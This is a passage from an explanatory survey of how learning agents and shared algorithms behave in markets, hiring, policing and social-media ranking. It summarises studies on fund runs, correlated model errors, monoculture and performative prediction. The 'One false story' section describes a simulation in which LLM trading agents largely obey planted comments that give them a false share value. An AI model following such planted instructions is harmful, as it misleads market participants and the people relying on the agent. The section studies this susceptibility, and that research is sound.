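| Number of others who redeem | Payoff from staying, θ = 0.6 | Payoff from staying, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.20 | $1.60 |
| 10 | $1.13 | $1.50 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| 29 | $0.79 | $1.05 |

At a strength of 0.6, an investor does better to stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and to redeem if more than 20 do. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an action pays more when others take it too, as in a bank run. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, although everyone earns more if all stay. At a strength of 0.8, staying is better whatever the others do, and below 0.5, redeeming is always better.

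With these fixed payoffs, the Q-learning agents coordinated well. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. That is the point where staying becomes the better choice if each of the others decides by tossing a coin, which is roughly how agents behave early in training.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. A fund with a strength of 0.8 had an 80% chance of a full return and a 20% chance of paying nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. Yet the Q-learning agents now left even when the fund's strength was around 0.8, where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

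The researchers explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that staying in the 0.8 fund is worth $1.60. Its learning rate is 0.1, so a default cuts the estimate by a tenth, to $1.44. Five defaults in a row bring it down to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but over tens of thousands of rounds it will almost certainly happen. The agent then redeems whenever it meets a fund of this strength, so it seldom corrects its estimate. Redeeming also lowers the payoff for agents that stay, which makes them more likely to redeem too.

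The same flaw made trading agents give up large orders. Excessive caution raised their joint profits at other people's expense, whereas in the fund it lowers the agents' own profits. Who loses depends on the market, so a regulator could not tell from the learning rule alone whether to expect high profits or a run.

Further tests support this explanation. When a failed fund paid $0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the agents stayed in funds with strengths about 0.2 lower than before. With a lower learning rate, they left later. To test whether the agents left only because redeeming was risk-free, the researchers made all 50 investors active, so that the fund could run out of cash and leave some redeemers with nothing. The agents then left even stronger funds, and the strength at which they switched to staying rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

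### Language models in the same fund

For the LLM agents, Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1, an openly available model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each investor was a separate request to the model with identical instructions. The agents calculated average payoffs instead of learning from experience, so default risk made almost no difference to them. In the fund with a strength of 0.6, for instance, they correctly calculated the break-even point as 20 redemptions.

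When both staying and leaving could be an equilibrium, the agents disagreed because they reasoned differently about one another. Some stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others left because they expected the safe choice, gave each possibility an even chance or guarded against the worst case. Each approach is defensible, but they led to partial redemptions that are hard to predict. The researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so tiny numerical differences between requests were apparently enough to change an agent's decision.

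In another version, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, and this made the agents' reasoning more uniform. They all assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and worked out that threshold. This is the textbook solution to a well-known type of game, and some of the agents named it in their reasoning. At a true strength of 0.55, 14 agents stayed and 16 left, and their choices differed only because their estimates did.

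Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier disagreement shows the model was not just repeating solutions from its training data. This is reasonable for the version with exact information but less persuasive for the version with private estimates. There, the agents may well have recognised a standard problem, whereas a real run on a fund would look less like a textbook exercise.

### How far the results carry over

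Goldstein treats external validity, the question of whether results hold outside the laboratory, as a minor concern because algorithms do not know that they are in one. In his slides, Goldstein (2026) claims only that such experiments are "less subject to" the problem than experiments on people. This milder claim is easier to defend and fits the 2025 paper, which is presented as a qualitative proof of concept.

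His argument works for a Q-learning agent, which acts only on a table of numbers. It is weaker for LLM agents, which read a description of their situation. When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", the agents were less likely to choose the action equivalent to redeeming, although the payoffs were the same. The researchers suspect that mentioning money makes the model more cautious. A real fund manager's instructions would differ from both versions.

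For both types of agent, the more serious doubts are about the market around them. The trading agents track only three quantities, while a real trading program may use hundreds. This simplification doesn't obviously exaggerate the results, since Dou and colleagues found that the price-trigger strategy grew stronger when agents remembered more past prices and orders. They also report that the results hold when the market maker is a Q-learning agent.

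The time needed for learning is a bigger obstacle. The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, by a strict test that required unchanged strategies for a million rounds. Dou and colleagues suggest treating each round as the last stretch of trading in an option or future about to expire. With one expiry per trading day, even 20 million rounds would take almost 80,000 years, and the market's rules would have to stay the same throughout. Training in a simulator would avoid the wait, but Calvano's pricing agents lost most of their restraint, at least temporarily, when they faced unfamiliar rivals.

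The main experiments also give all the agents the same learning algorithm and settings. Restraint persisted when two agents had different learning rates, but two firms' software would differ much more than that. Dou and colleagues reply that firms may build on similar underlying models. This is plausible, but they have no data on how similar the programs in use are.

Finally, the number of informed traders is fixed, so high profits never attract a newcomer. In the earlier example, two agents that behave like a perfect cartel buy 125 units each. If a third informed trader arrives and maximises its own profit, it also buys 125 units. Each trader is then buying what it would if all three were competing, even though neither incumbent has changed its order. The price rises from $1.50 to $1.75, and each incumbent's profit falls from $62.50 to $31.25. Dou and colleagues ran markets with up to nine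 agents, and in the quiet market Δ fell as the number rose beyond four, but those agents were there from the start and learned together. In a real market, a newcomer would first need to obtain the same information, which may be expensive or impossible. The simulated results are therefore most relevant to markets where only a few firms have access to that information.

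## Similar agents that err together

A few well-informed trading agents can profit at the expense of everyone else, but in most markets many firms read the same news with similar software, and none of them knows much more than the rest. If their mistakes are unrelated, some firms value a share too highly and others too low, so the errors roughly cancel out and the price ends up near the share's true value, but a mistake they all make moves the price away from it.

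### Why numbers do not cure a shared error

Suppose *N* agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

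[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second does not contain *N*, so it stays the same however many there are.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average error, ρ = 0 | Variance of the average error, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 0.30 |

In the table, σ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are only slightly more accurate than ten, and no group, however large, is more accurate than three or four independent agents.

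A high correlation is not harmful if the errors are small. Suppose better software cuts the variance of each agent's error, σ², from 1 to 0.5, while the correlation between errors, ρ, rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The floor on the variance of the crowd's average error, ρσ², then falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the average estimate of a large crowd improves even though its members have become more alike.

### Different models, similar mistakes

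Multiple-choice tests are a simple way to measure how alike language models are, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with usually ten possible answers, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

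Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often when both were wrong. In the second comparison, each of these factors added about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. One Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any link between the models.

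Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. More accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may come mostly from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether the same pattern appears in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market descriptions, five times each. The descriptions varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how its trades depended on the gap and treated the rest of each trade as "non-corrective" behaviour. They then calculated the correlation in this remainder between the models in each of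 the 21 pairs.

The correlation was higher for pairs of models with higher average scores on two measures of general ability, neither of which tests trading. Average ability and shared provider together explained about half of the variation between pairs, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. For the models as a group, the floor was 0.010, nearly half the variance of 0.021 for a single model's remainder.

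The link with ability calls for caution for three reasons. First, each of the seven models belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one erratic model can lower six correlations at once, and the usual significance tests overstate the evidence. Second, the remainder may not be an error. Two models that both buy because the price is rising will have correlated remainders, even though following the trend may be sensible. Third, Ross and colleagues show that ρ rises with ability but give the floor only for the group as a whole. If σ² falls fast enough as ability rises, more capable models could still lower the floor, so this experiment alone does not support the claim in their title.

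Firms could reduce the problem of similar models by choosing different providers, but only up to a point. Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared by agents from the same family of models, a part shared by all agents because they face the same circumstances, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose these parts have variances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If everyone uses one family, the variance of the agents' average cannot fall below 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, however many agents there are. With five equally popular and otherwise unrelated families, this floor drops to 0.2/5 + 0.3 = 0.34. Adding more families can bring it close to 0.3 but no lower, because all the agents still read the same news.

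### One false story

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's value started at $100, jumped to $120 at round 33 and fell to $90 at round 66. LLM agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value, along with recent prices and their own holdings. Noise traders bought and sold at random. Each simulation used copies of one model, and the researchers ran each set-up five times with different random numbers.

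As LLM agents replaced more of the noise traders, the price followed the value more closely. With LLM agents alone, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously when it detected a gap. The improvement is unsurprising, since any trader who reacts to value should do better than one who trades at random, but it shows that a group of identical agents can be useful when its information is good.

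In the next version, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were generic and conflicting, the agents still traded in the right direction every time. In the harmful version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's then moved the price towards the true value. With LLM agents alone, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

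The agents did more or less what the comments told them to do, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow planted instructions. Each set-up had only three runs, and no agent had a different source of information or could profit by checking the story. Every LLM agent in a run was also a copy of the same model, so the simulation could not test whether the similarity between different models, which Ross and colleagues had measured earlier, makes a market less stable.

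Something similar happened in a real market on 23 April 2013. Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, or about 1%, within a few minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost around $136 billion in value. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and prices had recovered by about 1:15.

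Some trading firms had programs that scanned news and social media, and the speed of the fall suggests these programs contributed to it. But people also read the tweet, and other programs sell because the price is falling. Market prices don't show how much each group contributed. Using a variety of models would not have helped much, since selling would have been reasonable if the White House had been attacked. The error came from the shared source, and it ended quickly because anyone could check the story against another source. The simulated agents, by contrast, read the same false claim for 100 rounds, and nobody corrected it.

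### A better algorithm and worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can do damage even when nobody supplies false information and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop.

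Suppose two firms are each hiring one of three candidates, who are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, or buy an algorithm that does so 60% of the time. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The following averages come from the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor.

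| Average value of one firm's hire | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses its recruiter | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| It uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then makes hires worth about $300 less than if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the second firm to hire takes a fresh look at the remaining candidates and may notice her. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a form of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower.

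The loss here is small and occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 62% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. Firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires in one, and the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, monoculture makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's algorithm than with an equally accurate recruiter of its own.

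Later theory also suggests that the average loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an exact worst-case bound for one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to "pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound of 2 on the price of anarchy when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings. They expect the usual loss to be much smaller. Raghavan co-wrote the original theorem, which gives some weight to his later view that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose.

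### Rejected by every employer

Even when the average loss is small, a few applicants can suffer a serious loss because every employer turns them down. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from late 2018 to 2022. The records came from pymetrics, which screened job applicants using online games. For each employer, the company trained a program to distinguish current employees from random people in pymetrics' database. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers' programs often used the same results.

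The programs rejected about 42% of applications. If their decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, and about one in 6,000 who applied for ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. These rough estimates ignore differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for these and still found many more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict.

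This does not show that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. Some applicants are less suited to most jobs, and employers with no shared vendor would also tend to reject them. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The companies' responses were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which removed most of the differences on which employers might have agreed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the excess is specific to shared screening software.

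The software itself provides stronger evidence of a link. At least 42 of the programs served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer was certain to be rejected by another using the same program if their game results were the same. Few applicants encountered the same program twice, though. In a simulation that put 939 applicants through 495 programs, even the least successful applicant passed 52. Applicants who applied to a realistic range of positions needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of failing everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applicants who pass also still have to go through a human recruiter.

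Using different language models may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. This would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm had picked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same model. Some of the 20% presumably had unsuitable CVs, so the figure includes justified rejections as well as shared mistakes.

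Hedden and Raghavan distinguish between getting an interview and getting a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill all of them, ten people are left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves on to the next person on its list. Monoculture then affects who goes without a job but not how many people do. They add that human recruiters also share prejudices, for example in favour of attractive candidates and against foreign accents, so replacing a shared algorithm with human recruiters would not make hiring judgements independent.

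This answers the claim that monoculture must create unemployment, but it is little comfort to someone rejected for years because of the same faulty score. Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection, that a shared system may stop learning. If a few recruiters happen to ignore someone's profile, a platform may show it less often and never collect evidence that the person would have been good at the job. This is the hot stove effect again, but it affects everyone who uses the platform. With separate systems, the person would more often get another chance.

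Similar models also have advantages. When Kim and colleagues allowed each firm to hire only one person, firms that used the most recent models made better hires than firms that chose models at random, even though the recent models agreed more with one another. Applicants who received offers were also more likely to get a job they preferred when firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

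### Faster runs

The number of jobs limits the damage from a shared mistake in hiring, but in a financial market, mistaken selling can trigger more selling. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe.

In their model, each investor decides whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Staying costs *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis. Running earns nothing and costs nothing. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience, θ. AI investors always get out if they try, but human investors are slower and succeed only with probability *p*. If AI makes up a share μ of the market and everyone tries to run, the share who get out is

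*m* = μ + (1 − μ)*p*.

Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An investor who is undecided between running and staying does not know how many others have seen worse news, and in this type of model regards every share getting out, from zero to *m*, as equally likely. The chance that there will be no crisis is therefore θ/*m*. Staying breaks even when *b* × θ/*m* = *c*, so investors run and cause a crisis if resilience is below

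θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [μ + (1 − μ)*p*].

If *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, the threshold rises with the share of AI investors.

| AI share of the market | A crisis occurs if resilience is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A system with a resilience of 0.45 is safe in the first two cases but not in the third. The underlying investments are the same, but more people can get out in time, which makes it riskier to stay.

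AI has two other effects in the model. More accurate private information makes investors behave more uniformly, so that nearly all of them run when resilience is just below the threshold and nearly all stay when it is just above, but it does not make a crisis more likely. Shared public information can make either a run or no run possible at the same level of resilience, because investors who see the same signal can all react to it in the same way. Similar AI models and common data suppliers would matter most for this second effect.

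Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is plausible for markets with electronic trading, but it does not follow from the formula, which describes a single decision and does not include time. They argue from theory and do not estimate *p* or μ for a real market. The formula also applies to any technology that helps people withdraw faster, not just AI. They also expect AI to reduce everyday price swings by absorbing small shocks, so a long calm period would not show that the system had become safer.

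### Herding and common information

An experiment at the Federal Reserve suggests that AI traders may copy one another less than people do. To see why copying can be a problem, suppose traders act one after another, and each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if his own tip is to sell, because two tips outweigh one. Everyone after him faces the same situation, so a long series of purchases can be based on just two tips. Economists call this an information cascade.

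Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment of this sort with language models in place of the finance professionals who had originally taken part. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private tip | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions that were part of a cascade | 0–9% | about 20% |

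When Hansen and Lee gave the models explicit guidance to maximise profit, the models began to form profitable cascades, although they still passed up most chances to do so. They also joined more cascades that lost money. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the figures for models without it may understate the risk.

These results need not conflict with those of Ross and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. In a herding experiment, the tips differ from one trader to the next, so a trader who trusts his own tip adds new information to the market. In the simulation with false comments, every agent received the same tip, so an agent that ignored the others and trusted what it had read would make the same mistake as they did. A low rate of copying therefore offers no protection against an error in a shared source, and it could make matters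 worse if some other traders have noticed that the story is false.

Identical models do not always act alike, as the split among LLM agents in the European Central Bank's mutual-fund experiment showed. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, no experiment has yet tested whether herding among AI agents increases in a crisis, when it would do the most damage.

Firms also have good reasons to differ. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a firm can gain by finding information that its competitors' shared algorithm lacks. Their argument is mainly about hiring, but the incentive is at least as strong in trading, where a fund that alone recognises a false story can buy from everyone who believes it. Funds also add their own data, risk limits and time horizons to whatever model they buy, so two funds that use the same language model to summarise news may still make different trades.

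The incentive to differ from competitors does not always keep firms from acting alike. The funds that lost money together in August 2007 held similar positions even though they were competitors and kept their strategies secret. Danielsson and Uthemann note that many firms buy data from the same few suppliers, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and must meet the same regulatory requirements. They expect the largest banks to build their own systems and medium-sized banks to choose from a small number of ready-made products. If so, the risk of shared error would be greatest among firms that cannot afford to build their own systems.

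The effect of similar AI signals on market losses is hard to measure from real portfolios. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, used 99.5 million holdings that American fund managers reported between 2013 and 2024, and estimated that similar signals make extreme losses 18–54% larger. But the filings do not show which managers use AI. Meng and Chen inferred a 70% adoption rate largely from the growing similarity of portfolios, which could equally come from the popularity of the same large technology shares. A direct test would need records of which models firms use and how those models respond to the same news.

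## Automated decisions in ranking, hiring and public benefits

Trading programs affect one another mainly through prices. Programs that direct police patrols, rank posts or screen job applicants instead affect the data their next versions learn from, because that data includes people's responses to the programs' decisions. The owner may then mistake a pattern the program helped create for one that would exist without it.

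### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical form to the problem of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that future cases will have the same distribution of features and outcomes as past ones. They replaced this fixed distribution with D(θ), which depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

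Firms usually deal with shifting data by retraining the model on the latest records. If θₜ is the current model, the next model, θₜ₊₁, is the one with the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ), the distribution that results from using θₜ. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining gives the same model again.

Suppose a model forecasts *f* incidents a week in an area, and police then record an average of 10 + 0.5*f* a week. The recorded average rises with the forecast because a higher forecast brings more patrols, which find incidents that nobody would have reported. Each time analysts retrain the model, the new forecast equals the average that police have just recorded.

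| Round | Forecast | Average incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

The forecast settles at 20, where *f* = 10 + 0.5*f*, which is twice the level without any forecast. As with forced selling, the formula is 10/(1 − 0.5), and the forecast would rise forever if each forecast incident added one or more recorded incidents.

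Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. They call D sensitive to degree ε if the distance between the data from two models is at most ε times the distance between the models. In the patrol example, ε is 0.5. Retraining converges if ε is small enough and the measure of error is smooth and curved enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

At 20, half of the next month's records exist only because of the forecast. The model still looks accurate because its forecast matches those records on average, and retraining will not change the forecast. To discover the forecast's effect on the records, the police would have to vary their patrols for reasons unrelated to the forecast and see how the records changed.

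The effect can also be beneficial. If patrols deter crime, so that each forecast incident prevents half an incident, the forecast settles at about 6.7 and again matches the records, but this time crime has fallen by a third. A forecast's accuracy therefore cannot show whether its effects were good or bad. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

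A model can reduce its errors by making people more predictable. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers would repay 70% of the time and the other half 30%, if all paid the same interest. The bank offers better terms to borrowers with higher repayment forecasts, so each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises the borrower's chance of repaying by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. If the bank repeatedly retrains the model on the results, the forecasts settle at 75% and 25%, which match the actual repayment rates. But the average squared error is slightly smaller if the bank forecasts 83% and 17%. Borrowers then repay 77% and 23% of the time, so the forecasts are exaggerated, but the two groups' repayment rates are further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

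This example is adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues. Two of them, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, later discussed its consequences in a survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023). A firm with little influence over people can predict them better only by learning more about them, while a firm with a lot of influence can also steer them towards behaviour that is more profitable for it.

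### Predictive policing

Police patrols are the best-studied case. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled one officer and two areas. Each day a program picks an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents recorded there so far. The officer goes there and records a crime if he finds one. Nobody records anything in the other area.

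If the two areas have the same crime rate and start with one recorded incident each, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, including one in which nearly all go to the same area. Chance differences early on become permanent because the program collects too little evidence from the neglected area to correct them. If an officer's chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the program eventually sends nearly all patrols to the second area. The study's goal was to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the first area 48%.

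In practice residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the police are. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the long-run division when the program uses both kinds of record. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, it gives the following results.

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to the 10% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
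| 100% | 48% |

Crime reports from the public never remove the distortion completely unless the program ignores what patrols find, but a moderate number removes most of it. The feedback loop should therefore be weak for burglary, which victims usually report, and strong for drug offences, which people rarely report. In an earlier simulation of drug offences, Kristian Lum and William Isaac used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California, and fed police records into the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. As patrols added new records, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

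Ensign and colleagues propose discounting the incidents that officers find in places they visit often. Their model leaves out deterrence and assumes that police and residents record crime with equal accuracy everywhere. Their results and the Oakland simulation show how a runaway loop can arise but do not measure one in a working police force. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the field, suggests judging a model by how strongly it changes its surroundings and how serious the changes are, and a model that directs drug patrols would rank high on both.

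### Adapting to the score

In the patrol example, the data change because the police act on the forecast. People who know that a program is judging them can also change the data. Researchers call this strategic adaptation when people improve the measured feature without improving the quality it stands for, which is one way Goodhart's law takes effect.

Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a credit score of at least 60. A loan is worth £100 to each applicant, and cosmetic changes that raise the score cost £10 per point. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 pays to reach 60. The lender notices that many borrowers with a score of exactly 60 default, and raises the threshold to 70. Now applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to pay, while those below 60 give up because reaching 70 would cost more than the loan is worth. The lender accepts the same people it would have accepted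 if nobody had adapted, but those between 60 and 70 now pay an average of about £50 to qualify for a loan they could previously get without this expense.

Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction and prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining still settles. They tested the idea on real data, but used a formula to simulate how applicants would react. A system that has settled can still be wasteful, as the lending example shows.

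Some adaptation is useful. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt to raise his score also becomes a safer borrower. Adaptation is wasteful when a feature is easier to fake than to improve, so a feature that worked for years can stop working once it becomes easy to fake.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies rank posts mainly by how likely each user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. An angry reply counts as engagement, so a ranking program can learn to show people posts that annoy them.

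Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, in random order. Because each user rated both sets, differences between users could not explain the results.

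| Political tweets | Algorithm's choice | Latest tweets from followed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The tweets the algorithm selected also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The algorithm showed users more tweets from the other side (last row of the table), which contradicts the common idea that ranking programs hide opposing views. Users had already filtered out most such views by choosing which accounts to follow.

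To find out what users wanted, the researchers asked them, for each tweet, whether they would like to see more like it. Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological feed, a very small difference. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm still succeeded at its narrow objective, since Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform.

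Ranking by stated wishes also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected tweets by users' answers, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side dropped out. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform has far more and might find civil posts from opponents.

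More recent research on X also finds a gap between engagement and what users say they value. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that agreed with them. This may be partly because people choose the accounts they follow, and would probably find posts from strangers less congenial even if X picked them at random. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids this problem by reordering posts within the same feed. The order based on users' values was almost unrelated to the engagement order, with an average correlation of 0.06. This means that the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, when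 chance would give 50%, which suggests that the engagement ranking neither favours nor penalises posts that match users' values.

None of these comparisons measures how writers adapt. If angry posts reach more people, some writers will post more of them, and the chronological feed will become angrier too. The difference Milli and colleagues measured would then understate the algorithm's full effect. But they mention large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in users' political hostility after up to three months. These experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so they could not detect an effect that depends on everyone writing differently.

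### The lost value of a tailored letter

Employers can learn something about applicants from whether they took the time to tailor a letter to the job. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such signals work. Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelancer's expected income by $2. Writing one takes $1 worth of time for a capable freelancer, who understands the task quickly, and $3 worth for a less capable one. Only the capable freelancer writes one, so employers can use the letter to tell them apart. If a language model lets both produce one for a few cents, both do, and employers can no longer tell who is more capable.

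Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded the cover letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job description, for a total score from 0 to 18. It gave no credit for tailoring if a letter was nearly identical to another by the same person. The researchers also knew how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job description.

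| | Before ChatGPT's release | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time spent | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Value to employers of one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |

The last row shows how much more an applicant could charge for the same chance of being hired. Before ChatGPT, employers valued signs that the applicant had understood the job, but paid no clear premium for good English or a professional tone. When the same person spent longer on a letter, it usually scored higher, and higher scores predicted that the person hired would complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, scores no longer predicted success. Among letters written with the AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, those that took less time scored higher.

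Each applicant who uses such a tool saves time and may look better than rivals, but employers can then learn a little less from every other applicant's letter.

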